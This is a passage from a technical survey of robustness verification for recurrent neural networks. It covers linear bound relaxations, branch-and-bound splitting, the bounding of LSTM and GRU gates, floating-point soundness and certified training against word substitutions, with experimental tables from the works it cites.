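The upper line for ReLU is exact at both ends of the interval and least accurate at zero, where it exceeds the true value by $-lu/(u-l)$. On the interval from −1 to 1, the excess is 0.5. If this excess arises at one step of a one-neuron network and the ReLU is active at the next ten steps, each of those steps multiplies the excess by the recurrent weight $w$. The result is $0.5\,w^{10}$, which is about 3.1 for a weight of 1.2 and about 0.05 for a weight of 0.8.

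This error exists only in the verifier's calculation. For the input that puts the pre-activation at zero, the network stores exactly 0. If an attacker did raise the state by 0.5, the same weights would produce a real difference of 3.1 ten steps later, and a sound certificate would have to allow for it. Networks that amplify real disturbances therefore tend to amplify relaxation error too.

In larger networks, many neurons have input intervals that contain zero at many steps. A later ReLU with such an interval shrinks the error from earlier steps, because the slope of its upper line, $u/(u-l)$, is below 1. But it also adds new error. The accumulated error widens the intervals at later steps, which makes the linear bounds there looser. On an interval from $-a$ to $a$, the upper line is $a/2$ above the ReLU at zero, so doubling the interval's width doubles this gap.

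POPQORN bounds each class score separately, which adds avoidable error. Suppose two scores are $x + 1$ and $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The first is always larger by 1, but its lower bound is 0 and the second's upper bound is 1, so the verifier cannot certify the input. Bounding the difference between the scores gives the correct margin of 1. In the formula above, this only requires replacing row $j$ of $W_o$ and the matching bias with the differences between the two classes' rows and biases.

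### Certified radii and successful attacks

Ko and colleagues measured how far their bounds were from known attacks. They trained twelve vanilla RNNs and LSTMs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each image cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames. For each image, they used binary search to find the largest $\varepsilon$ that POPQORN could certify, raising $\varepsilon$ after each success and lowering it after each failure. No formula gives this radius directly because the enclosing lines depend on $\varepsilon$.

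They then looked for the smallest change that flipped the label, using an adapted version of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack. The table gives averages for networks with 32 hidden neurons when the limit applies to each pixel separately.

| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Smallest attack found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
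| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest change that can flip a label lies between the two figures. From 4 to 14 steps, the certified radius falls by more than half, while the attacks need slightly larger changes. Accumulating relaxation error would produce this pattern. However, the attack first finds a change that flips the label and only then reduces its size, so it may miss smaller changes that also work. The ratios are lower when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change to each frame, at about 7 for the vanilla network at 4 steps and 15 at 14 steps.

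Ko and colleagues also computed CLEVER, which estimates the smallest harmful change but gives no guarantee. The estimate was usually much closer than the certified radius to the size of the changes used in successful attacks, but it could overstate robustness. For the 14-step vanilla network with 32 neurons, when the limit applied to the sum of all changes within a frame, CLEVER averaged 1.93, while attacks succeeded with changes averaging 1.63.

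Computing the certified radii for 1,000 sequences on 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for LSTMs with 14.

In two further experiments, Ko and colleagues let only one frame change and used the certified radius to judge which frames matter most. In a question that an LSTM classified as asking about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest radii. On pen strokes that draw digits, later points tended to have larger radii than earlier ones, which they explain by the fact that a point affects only the shape drawn after it. Relaxation error could also contribute, because an early frame's influence passes through more relaxed steps, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that the network is sensitive to that frame.

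### Splitting a neuron's interval

A verifier can remove some of this error by splitting a problem into cases. If a pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, for example, the verifier can consider values from −1 to 0 and values from 0 to 1 separately. ReLU is linear in each case, so neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. Every real run falls into at least one of the cases, so certifying both certifies the original problem.

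Lin and Hong split only a few of the neurons that cross zero, because splitting all of them would bring back the exponential number of patterns. They start with POPQORN's bounds. If these fail, they give each neuron at each step an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much it contributes to the right class's score. Of the neurons that cross zero, they keep the five with the highest attribution scores and split the earliest in the sequence first, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the bounds at later steps. After each split, they recompute the later intervals in both branches and repeat the backward pass. If a branch still fails, they split the next neuron on the list. They set a limit of 31 splits, the most that five levels of splitting allow ($1+2+4+8+16 = 31$).

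In their worked example, where the bounds were 0.18 and 0.21 before the split, two neurons have pre-activation ranges that cross zero. The range is −0.04 to 0.09 for the neuron at the first step and −0.02 to 0.05 for the one at the second. By the formula above, the neurons' upper lines are off by up to about 0.028 and 0.014. The first neuron's error is larger and also passes through one more step before the output. Splitting only that neuron is enough to certify both branches.

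Lin and Hong tested the method on vanilla RNNs with 16 to 128 neurons. One set of networks classified CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes) cut into 8 to 32 frames, and the other classified pen strokes of 30 to 45 points. For each of 50 sequences, they raised $\varepsilon$ in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting at that $\varepsilon$. The table shows how often splitting succeeded where the plain bounds had failed.

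| Data and steps | ReLU, 16 neurons | tanh, 16 neurons | ReLU, 64 neurons | tanh, 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Strokes, 30 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Strokes, 45 | 5 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Splitting helped less on longer sequences, where the same 31 splits removed a smaller share of the accumulated error. Wider networks were also generally harder to verify. With 128 neurons and tanh, splitting recovered 3 of 50 stroke sequences at 30 steps and none at 35 or 40.

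These counts may overstate the improvement. A recovery means that splitting certified the first radius at which the plain bounds failed, which was usually only 0.001 above a radius they had already certified. The experiment did not measure how much further splitting could extend the certified radius.

Splitting took longer than plain propagation on average for both activations and at every sequence length. The tanh networks consistently took longer than the ReLU networks, because the verifier has to find new enclosing lines for tanh in each branch, whereas a split ReLU becomes exact. The time needed to compute the attribution scores rose steadily with sequence length and was similar for both activations. Checking the branches took most of the running time.

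### Branch-and-bound for other nonlinear functions

This repeated splitting is called branch-and-bound, and it was already standard for feedforward ReLU networks. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended it to nearly any nonlinear function, including the products in LSTM gates. Their method, GenBaB, keeps a pool of unverified cases. It takes out a case, splits one neuron's interval, computes new bounds for both halves and puts back any half it still cannot verify. It stops when the pool is empty or time runs out.

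For a smooth function such as tanh, zero is not always the best place to split, so GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for LSTMs, but it is done only once per model. Lin and Hong use the same area rule to split LSTM gates.

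GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Running a full backward pass for every candidate would be too slow, so the verifier stores bounds on each neuron as linear functions of the input during the first pass. To assess a split, it updates only the linear relaxations directly after that neuron and uses the stored bounds for everything earlier. This estimate targets the verifier's error more directly than an attribution score does, since a neuron can contribute a lot to a class score even if its relaxation is already tight. In an LSTM, splitting the cell state can tighten two relaxations, because the cell state is both multiplied by the forget gate and passed through a tanh.

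A split also tells the verifier something about the inputs, and ignoring this can waste the split. In the one-neuron example, the true minimum of the final state was 1, but the verifier's bound was 0.5. Splitting the first neuron at zero gives two cases:

- If $x_1 \le 0$, the first state is 0, so $h_2 = x_2$, which is at least 1.
- If $x_1 \ge 0$, then $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at least 1.

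But if the verifier minimises $x_1 + x_2$ over the original perturbation set, it will use $x_1 = -1$, which is outside the second case, and get a bound of 0, which is worse than the bound before the split.

GenBaB prevents this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\beta \ge 0$ that the verifier chooses. In the second case, it minimises $x_1 + x_2 - \beta x_1$. Subtracting $\beta x_1$ cannot raise the value, because $x_1$ is not negative in this case, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 1$, the $x_1$ terms cancel and the bound is 1. The bounds in both cases now exceed the classifier's threshold of 0.8. The procedure that Lin and Hong describe has no such term. It changes the intervals and lines in each branch but takes the extremes over the whole original perturbation set, so it probably misses some certificates that the same splits could provide.

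Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on three LSTMs, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They compared it with PROVER, a 2021 verifier designed for recurrent networks, and with their own linear bounds without splitting. The table shows how many images each method certified.

| Method | MNIST, 7 frames, 32 neurons | CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 neurons | CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
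| PROVER | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| Linear bounds, no splitting | 82 | 16 | 9 |
| GenBaB | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| Most that could be certified | 98 | 100 | 100 |

On MNIST, most of the improvement over PROVER came from better linear bounds, and splitting verified only two more images. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound for ReLU, so a verifier can search for the slope that gives the best final bound. In the one-neuron example, a horizontal lower line would have given the exact answer without a split. The verifier optimises its lines for the other nonlinear functions similarly.

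On CIFAR-10, splitting added four images for the smaller network and five for the larger one. Shi and colleagues had already removed the images that basic linear bounds could certify and those on which an attack succeeded, so the low totals do not represent certified accuracy. GenBaB still left 80 and 86 of the remaining 100 images undecided, even though the sequences had only four frames and each pixel could change by at most 1/255. Splitting helped far more on some other architectures, raising the number of certified images from 4 to 60 out of 100 on one feedforward network with sine activations.

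### Recurrent networks in the 2026 competition

These techniques also work well on other networks in the annual verification contest. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 again combined linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on GPUs. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won both tracks and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

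SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entrant, used optimised linear bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24.

The report describes 26 of the contest's 30 benchmarks, and none of the 26 contains a recurrent network. It gives no architecture for the other four, which account for 200 of the 3,618 problems. Two of these are variants of ACAS Xu, a feedforward benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance. The other two are called "adaptive cruise control" and "smart turn multimodal", and either could in principle include a recurrent component.

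Some benchmarks involve sequences, but their networks are not recurrent. In one, a convolutional network estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts from a fixed window of sensor readings. In another, a language model turns each sentence into a single vector, which a small feedforward network then classifies, and the tools verify only the feedforward network.

The entrants that list support for recurrent networks are α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT. Comparisons for recurrent networks still depend on developers' own tests, such as those on the three LSTMs above.

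## Computed bounds for the gates of LSTM and GRU networks

An LSTM's gates multiply one quantity by another, so a verifier has to bound functions of two variables as well as single-variable curves. Each LSTM unit computes three products at every step. Two of them, the input gate times the candidate and the output gate times the tanh of the cell state, have the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. The third, the forget gate times the old cell value, has the form $\sigma(x)\,y$. A layer of 32 units running for seven steps contains 672 such products, and a verifier has to place one plane above and one below each of them before it can substitute backward.

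### A twisted surface between two planes

Suppose the verifier knows that $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. At the corners of this square, $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ takes these values:

| | $y=-1$ | $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | −0.205 | 0.205 |
| $x=1$ | −0.557 | 0.557 |

Opening the gate by raising $x$ from $-1$ to $1$ increases the product when $y=1$ and decreases it when $y=-1$. A plane has the same slope in $x$ everywhere, so it cannot match the product at both values of $y$.

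This twist forces a gap between the two planes. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. A plane below the surface can be no higher than 0.205 at one corner and −0.557 at the opposite one, so its height at the centre is at most −0.176. By the same reasoning, a plane above the surface is at least 0.176 high at the centre. The gap there is therefore at least 0.35, whichever planes the verifier chooses. If it uses only the interval from −0.557 to 0.557, the gap is 1.11.

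No formula gives the best planes for a general rectangle. POPQORN searched for them by gradient descent, separately for each product, which made it slow on LSTMs.

### Parallel planes from a case analysis

In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, replaced this search with formulas. Their verifier represents possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed multiples of error terms that each range from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share its error term, so some of the uncertainty cancels when the network subtracts one from another. For a product, the verifier uses

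$$z = Ax + By + \frac{C_1+C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2-C_1}{2}\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

The new error term $e_{\text{new}}$ has the same weight everywhere, so the upper and lower planes have to be parallel.

Cert-RNN has a coarse version that bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and their product in turn, adding an error term each time. On the square above, it bounds the product by $0.381y \pm 0.217$. The full version bounds the whole function with only one error term, using one of nine cases depending on the signs of $x$ and $y$. On the same square it gives $0.381y \pm 0.182$, which reduces the gap between the upper and lower bounds from 0.43 to 0.36.

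Du and colleagues compared both versions with POPQORN on 32-unit LSTMs that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the average certified radius and, in brackets, the reported running time in minutes.

| Frames | POPQORN | Cert-RNN, coarse | Cert-RNN, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 (46.8) | 0.0132 (0.9) | 0.0187 (2.7) |
| 4 | 0.0093 (551.7) | 0.0071 (7.6) | 0.0095 (29.2) |
| 7 | 0.0054 (1,522.8) | 0.0031 (20.8) | 0.0056 (91.0) |

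With one frame, where the network never uses its recurrence, the radius for the full version of Cert-RNN is 23% larger than POPQORN's. With seven frames the difference is only 4%, but Cert-RNN is still about 17 times faster. These radii are for changes to one frame at a time. Du and colleagues tested changes to all frames only on vanilla networks.

### Planes fitted to sample points

PROVER, the verifier of Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, does not require parallel planes. It looks for the lower plane that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface, and does the same for the upper plane. An exact solution would have to respect the surface at infinitely many points, so PROVER draws 100 random points $(x_i, y_i)$ from the rectangle and solves

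$$\min_{A,B,C}\ \sum_{i=1}^{100} \big(\sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i) - (Ax_i+By_i+C)\big)$$

subject to the plane lying on or below the surface at each of these points. This is a linear program with three unknowns, which standard solvers handle quickly.

A plane that stays below the surface at every sample point can still rise above it between those points. Suppose the only samples on our square are its four corners. One solution, after rounding, is $-0.176x + 0.205y - 0.177$, which lies below the surface at all four. But at $x=-1$ and $y=-0.53$, the plane is at −0.110 and the surface is at −0.131. A verifier that used this plane would rule out values that the network can produce, and its proofs could be false.

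PROVER therefore measures how far the plane rises above the surface and lowers it by that amount. The worst point must be a corner, a point on an edge where the difference between surface and plane stops changing along that edge, or an interior point where it stops changing in both directions. For each possibility there is an equation that PROVER can solve directly. On the edge $x=-1$ of the example, the equation is

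$$1-\tanh^2(y) = \frac{0.205}{\sigma(-1)} \approx 0.762,$$

which gives $y \approx \pm 0.53$. At −0.53 the plane is 0.021 too high, and no other point is worse. Changing the constant from −0.177 to −0.198 makes the plane a valid lower bound on the whole square. For interior points, the equation is a quartic in $\sigma(x)$. For the simpler product $\sigma(x)\,y$, the worst point is always on the boundary.

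Better samples reduce the loss from this correction, because a well-chosen plane on this square needs a constant of only −0.177. The paper's worked example seems to contain the kind of error that the offset step should remove. The stated lower plane is about 0.26 above the surface at one corner of the rectangle, where $x=1.6$ and $y=-0.79$.

### Tuning the planes to the property

The plane with the least volume is not always the most useful one. Both of these planes lie below the surface on our square:

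$$L_1 = -0.15x + 0.23y - 0.177, \qquad L_2 = -0.08x + 0.30y - 0.177.$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ have the same height at the centre, so the volume between each bound and the product is the same. Which one gives the tighter result depends on the rest of the calculation. For a lower bound on the product minus $0.30y$, $L_2$ gives −0.257, because it cancels the $y$ term, and $L_1$ gives −0.397. For a lower bound on the product plus $0.15x$, $L_1$ gives −0.407 and $L_2$ gives −0.547.

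PROVER has an optional second stage that takes the property into account. It cuts the rectangle along its diagonals into four triangles, then fits one plane to samples from each triangle and one to samples from the whole rectangle. All five planes must be valid over the whole rectangle. PROVER then takes a weighted average of them, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Any such average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so PROVER can adjust the weights without losing soundness. It adjusts them by gradient descent, for up to 100 rounds per wrong class, to raise the lower bound on the correct class's lead.

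Unlike the splits in GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, the division into triangles only guides the sampling and creates no separate cases.

Ryou and colleagues tested both stages on correctly classified digit images, allowing every pixel in every frame to change by 0.01. On a one-layer LSTM with four frames and 32 units per layer, tuning raised the share certified from 89% to 91%. With three layers, the share rose from 65% to 95%. They suggest that tuning helps deeper networks more because the optimiser has more weights to adjust. With one layer and seven frames, the share rose from 56% to 63%.

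A separate test on ten images allowed changes only to the first of seven frames. PROVER took 65 seconds per image to find the largest certifiable radius with single planes and 348 seconds with tuned planes, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of PROVER also certified larger radii than POPQORN.

### A penalty on tilt

DeepPrism, the 2025 verifier of Lin and colleagues, starts from the solid enclosed by the two planes and the sides of the rectangle. The solid's volume equals the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. DeepPrism minimises

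$$\alpha \cdot \text{height} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{tilt},$$

where the height is that central distance and the tilt adds up how far each plane's corners are above or below its centre. The tilt stands in for the solid's surface area, which is harder to minimise directly. Lin and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.001 and settled on 0.674.

Choosing the two planes together, which they present as a difference from PROVER, would give the same result as choosing them separately, because the height and the tilt are each a sum of one term per plane and no constraint links the planes. The volume term is not really new either, since PROVER's average distance at the sample points approaches it as the number of points grows, as Lin and colleagues note. The real change is the penalty on tilt, which favours $L_1$ over $L_2$. DeepPrism still imposes its constraints only at sample points,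 so it needs the offset step too.

The formula can also allow more volume to make the planes flatter. When we apply it to our square exactly as published, it gives a lower plane of about $-0.15x + 0.15y - 0.257$, and the central gap grows from 0.35 to 0.51. DeepPrism's better results therefore can't come only from fitting each surface more tightly.

Those results are large on small networks. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images each verifier certified when every pixel could change by 0.012. All three verifiers used single planes without tuning. RNN-Guard is Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method for multi-frame attacks.

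| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took about 10 to 20% longer than PROVER, and its lead fell from 38 images to 7 as the one-layer network grew from 32 to 128 units. That lead was measured against PROVER without its tuning stage, and tuning can matter more than the choice of objective. On their own two-layer network, at a perturbation of 0.013, Ryou and colleagues certified 39% of images with single planes and 89% with tuned ones. When Lin and colleagues let both verifiers combine several planes, DeepPrism was only slightly better and took longer. They did not compare DeepPrism with GenBaB, which had already outperformed PROVER on LSTMs.

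### Dividing the rectangle more finely

Lin and colleagues also tested how different ways of dividing the rectangle affect the tuned version of DeepPrism. The table shows results for four-frame networks with 32 units per layer at a perturbation of 0.020. Running times are relative to the time with two triangles on the same network.

| Division | Two layers: certified | Time | One layer: certified | Time |
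|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 triangles | 18% | 1.0 | 21% | 1.0 |
| 4 rectangles | 54% | 1.5 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 9 rectangles | 57% | 2.2 | 23% | 3.2 |
| 16 rectangles | 64% | 2.7 | 23% | 3.6 |

On the two-layer network, dividing the rectangle into four gives most of the improvement and takes 50% more time. Dividing it into sixteen adds another 10 percentage points. On the one-layer network, no division certified more than 23%. The shape of the pieces also matters. On the two-layer network, halving the rectangle in one direction certified only 7%, while halving it in the other certified 28%.

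### What changes for a GRU

A GRU computes its new state as $(1-z)\odot n + z\odot h_{t-1}$, where $z = \sigma(x)$ is a gate, $n$ is the candidate and $h_{t-1}$ is the old state. Since $1-\sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, both products have forms that LSTM verifiers already enclose. The two weights always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds the products separately can lose this constraint. Suppose $n$ and $h_{t-1}$ are both 1 and $z$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The new state is exactly 1, but adding separate intervals for the products gives a range from 0.4 to 1.6. Bounding the products with planes preserves more of the constraint because both products depend on the same $x$.

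Ryou and colleagues expected PROVER to extend easily to GRUs, and Du and colleagues left GRUs to future work, but neither group tested one. Xie and Alanwar tested intervals and zonotopes on trained GRUs and LSTMs. The intervals stopped being informative after a few dozen tokens, whereas the zonotopes stayed informative longer with more error terms.

Xie and Alanwar also constructed a two-unit LSTM that shows interval bounds can be very loose even without difficult products. Its gates are constant and disturbances in the actual network die out, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps all reachable states arbitrarily close together. Yet for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, the computed interval for the hidden state eventually approaches a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2. This happens because some recurrent weights are positive and others negative, and their effects cancel in the network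 but not in interval arithmetic.

### Certifying a speech classifier from the waveform

An attacker who alters a recording changes the waveform, and the LSTM reads features computed from it. Ryou and colleagues therefore extended PROVER to the preprocessing, which they arranged in four stages:

1. A matrix multiplication combines a filter that reduces the imbalance between low and high frequencies, a window that fades the edges of each frame, and a Fourier transform.
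2. The program squares each result to get the energy at each frequency.
3. A second matrix multiplication adds up the energy in ten frequency bands spaced to imitate human hearing.
4. The program takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

PROVER represents the matrix multiplications exactly and bounds the squares and logarithms above and below with straight lines. If $x$ lies between 1 and 5, the natural lower line for the square is $6x-9$, which touches the curve at the midpoint. At $x=1$ this line falls to −3, and a negative number has no logarithm. PROVER instead uses a line close to $4x-4$ that stays just above zero. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the sloping lines with plain intervals, the share of spoken digits that the single-plane version certified at −80 decibels fell from 70% to 20%.

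The decibel figure compares the largest allowed change with the loudest sample in the recording. At −80 decibels, each sample can change by up to one ten-thousandth of that peak. In a 16-bit recording that uses the full range, this is about three of the smallest steps the format can store. At −100 decibels the limit is about a third of a step, so the certificate covers only changes too small to save in such a file.

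Ryou and colleagues tested two classifiers of single spoken words. For Google Speech Commands, which has 35 words, tuned PROVER certified 75% of correctly classified recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. The network classified 80% of recordings correctly, so the 46% corresponds to about 37% of all recordings.

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with single planes on their own networks. On Speech Commands, PROVER certified 44 of 100 recordings at −100 decibels and DeepPrism certified 46. At −80 decibels, both certified 3. Dividing each rectangle into sixteen raised DeepPrism's figure to 67 at −100 decibels and 6 at −80, but took about 30 times as long at the first level and 45 times at the second. Both verifiers did much better on a dataset of spoken digits, where PROVER certified 70 of 100 recordings at −80 decibels and DeepPrism certified 72.

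A certificate from this pipeline guarantees that no change to the waveform within the limit will alter the predicted word, even if the attacker changes every sample. It does not cover louder background noise, echo, a shift in time or another person saying the same word, and it does not apply to transcribing continuous speech.

### The size of the verified networks

All these networks are tiny compared with deployed ones. The Speech Commands network that Ryou and colleagues verified has two LSTM layers of 50 units and about 43,000 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. Deployed speech recognisers commonly have tens of millions of parameters, and some have more than a billion. They also often read around 100 frames per second of audio, whereas the spoken-digit recordings averaged 14.7 frames each.

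The largest network in these experiments recognises six human activities from phone motion sensors. It has four layers of 256 units and roughly two million parameters. Tuned PROVER certified more of this network's inputs than single planes did at every perturbation tested. PROVER also ran faster here than on the speech networks, because there were fewer wrong classes to rule out.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed program

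The offset step makes a plane valid in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ryou and colleagues mention rounding only where they use a margin of $10^{-5}$ to keep the input to the logarithm above zero. Lin and colleagues do not discuss it. Neither group claims that its certificates hold for the rounded computation of a deployed network.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding inside the verifier would not fully solve this, because the result of computer addition can depend on the order of the terms. In standard double precision, for example, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ give slightly different results. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. A verifier that follows one order may miss an output that another order produces, even if it rounds every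 bound outward.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on a convolutional digit classifier that they had altered to behave differently in different computing environments. Every verifier certified images in at least one case where the deployed network could misclassify them. One of the eight was DeepPoly, whose backward substitution method PROVER and DeepPrism also use. The test did not include a recurrent network, and an ordinary trained network is unlikely to magnify rounding differences in this way. The result matters most when the user does not trust the network's supplier, who may have set the weights to exploit such differences.

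Interval bounds hold for the deployed program if it always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches the program's order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues offer no general method for environments where the order varies. Researchers are still working on the problem, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

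## Certified training and edits to text

Relaxation error prevents verifiers from certifying many inputs of ordinarily trained networks. Certified training addresses this by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set for every training example, then adjusting the weights to improve the worst output that the bounds allow.

### Training on the worst case inside the bounds

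Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low score. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, instead minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,f + \kappa\,u,$$

where $f$ is the loss on the unaltered example, $u$ is an upper bound on the loss over the perturbation set, and $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1. They compute $u$ by interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network. Gradient descent can lower $u$ in the same way as $f$.

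Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different bounds. Suppose a score is $3a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are both copies of the input $x$. The score always equals $x$, so changing $x$ by 0.1 changes the score by 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, so it gives a bound of 0.5 on the change. A network that outputs $a$ alone computes the same score with an exact interval, and training on $u$ favours that network.

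Xie and Alanwar measured the effect on real networks by dividing the loss of margin computed from interval bounds by the loss estimated from the network's gradients. For state space models and similar networks, this ratio was between 508 and 178,000 after ordinary training and about 2 after certified training.

Certified training lowers accuracy because the network has to disregard useful evidence that an attacker could alter. It also penalizes outputs that the bounds allow but no input produces, so it can rule out weights that would have been both accurate and robust. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network that classifies film reviews fell from 89% to 81% accuracy on unaltered test reviews. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

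Certified training works better when it starts with small perturbation sets and gradually enlarges them. Jia and colleagues' LSTM reached 62.5% certified accuracy on development data with this method, but only 43.7% when they used the full sets from the start.

Certified training could in principle make a network easier to analyse without making it more robust. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) tested this on small convolutional networks by trying every combination of up to three keyboard typos in a sentence. Adversarial training, which trains on alterations found by an attack, gave 74.9% accuracy against that attack but only 25.8% in the exhaustive test. Certified training gave 73.1% in the exhaustive test, so it did make the networks more robust. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared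 with 79.8% after ordinary training.

### RNN-Guard and its conflicting results

RNN-Guard applies certified training to recurrent networks when every input frame may be changed at once. Zhang and colleagues found that plain zonotopes became too loose on the large sets of inputs this allows, so they combined each zonotope with a box and called the result InterZono.

For example, on the interval from −2 to 2, the zonotope encloses tanh between two parallel lines, $0.482x \pm 0.283$, which allow outputs as high as 1.25, although tanh never exceeds 1. The box gives the exact range, from −0.964 to 0.964, but discards the relation between input and output. InterZono keeps both the zonotope and the box, using the tighter limits to enclose the next nonlinear function and the zonotope to let shared uncertainty cancel later.

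On an LSTM with 32 units that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, InterZono raised certified accuracy from 6.80% with zonotopes to 14.81%, in about the same running time. The gains on GRUs were below 1.1 percentage points. The networks in this comparison that classify Yelp reviews have exactly the same reported clean accuracy as those trained with RNN-Guard, so the comparison probably used networks already trained to suit InterZono's bounds.

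Zhang and colleagues then compared RNN-Guard with ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training, and certified training based on POPQORN and Cert-RNN. For each network, RNN-Guard's certified accuracy was 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The table shows five of the twelve networks. Every coordinate of every word vector could change by up to 0.03, or up to 0.05 for the toxic comments. PGD is a standard gradient-based attack, and the adaptive attack searches over many combinations of attack methods and settings.

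| Data and network | Best alternative, certified | RNN-Guard, certified | RNN-Guard under PGD | RNN-Guard under adaptive attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, vanilla, 32 units | 49.82% | 65.29% | 65.68% | 61.37% | 75.00% | 67.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM, 32 units | 1.00% | 65.29% | 67.61% | 56.80% | 75.24% | 73.94% |
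| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU, 32 units | 4.83% | 64.58% | 67.14% | 57.94% | 75.46% | 73.72% |
| Toxic comments, vanilla, 32 units | 38.44% | 76.41% | 78.55% | 36.56% | 88.24% | 87.07% |
| Yelp, GRU, 64 units | 0.00% | 67.65% | 69.90% | Not tested | 79.60% | 73.14% |

Across all twelve networks, RNN-Guard cost between 0 and 7.8 percentage points of clean accuracy.

The adaptive results are incompatible with the certificates. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, but all eight networks that faced the adaptive attack scored below their certified accuracy, the toxic-comment network in the table by about 40 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the settings as the same and do not explain the discrepancy. The attack may have used larger changes or different inputs, or the certification program may contain an error. Until someone finds the cause, the certified figures are weak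 evidence.

The certified comparison also favours RNN-Guard because it uses the same bounds that RNN-Guard optimises. Against the adaptive attack, RNN-Guard still did best on all eight networks, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 2.5 to 31.8 points. On the 32-unit LSTM, one form of adversarial training reached 54.26% and RNN-Guard reached 56.80%.

One training pass through the Rotten Tomatoes data took 3,487 seconds for the 32-unit LSTM, compared with 9.4 seconds for ordinary training. On Yelp, a pass took nearly 13 hours. Jia and colleagues' interval bounds made training only two to four times slower.

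### From word vectors to synonym sets

RNN-Guard's certificates cover small changes to word vectors, but someone who can only type text has to swap whole words. The LSTMs and GRUs take vectors of 50 coordinates as input, and a replacement word falls outside the certified set if its vector differs from the original by more than 0.03 in any coordinate. The set around a word may therefore contain no other word. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that word substitution is outside their threat model.

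Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace any word with one of up to eight neighbours in a vector space adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. At test time, a language model removes replacements that make the text much less likely.

If each word in a ten-word sentence has five alternatives, there are $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possible sentences. The verifier needs only ten boxes. For each word, it takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the six vectors:

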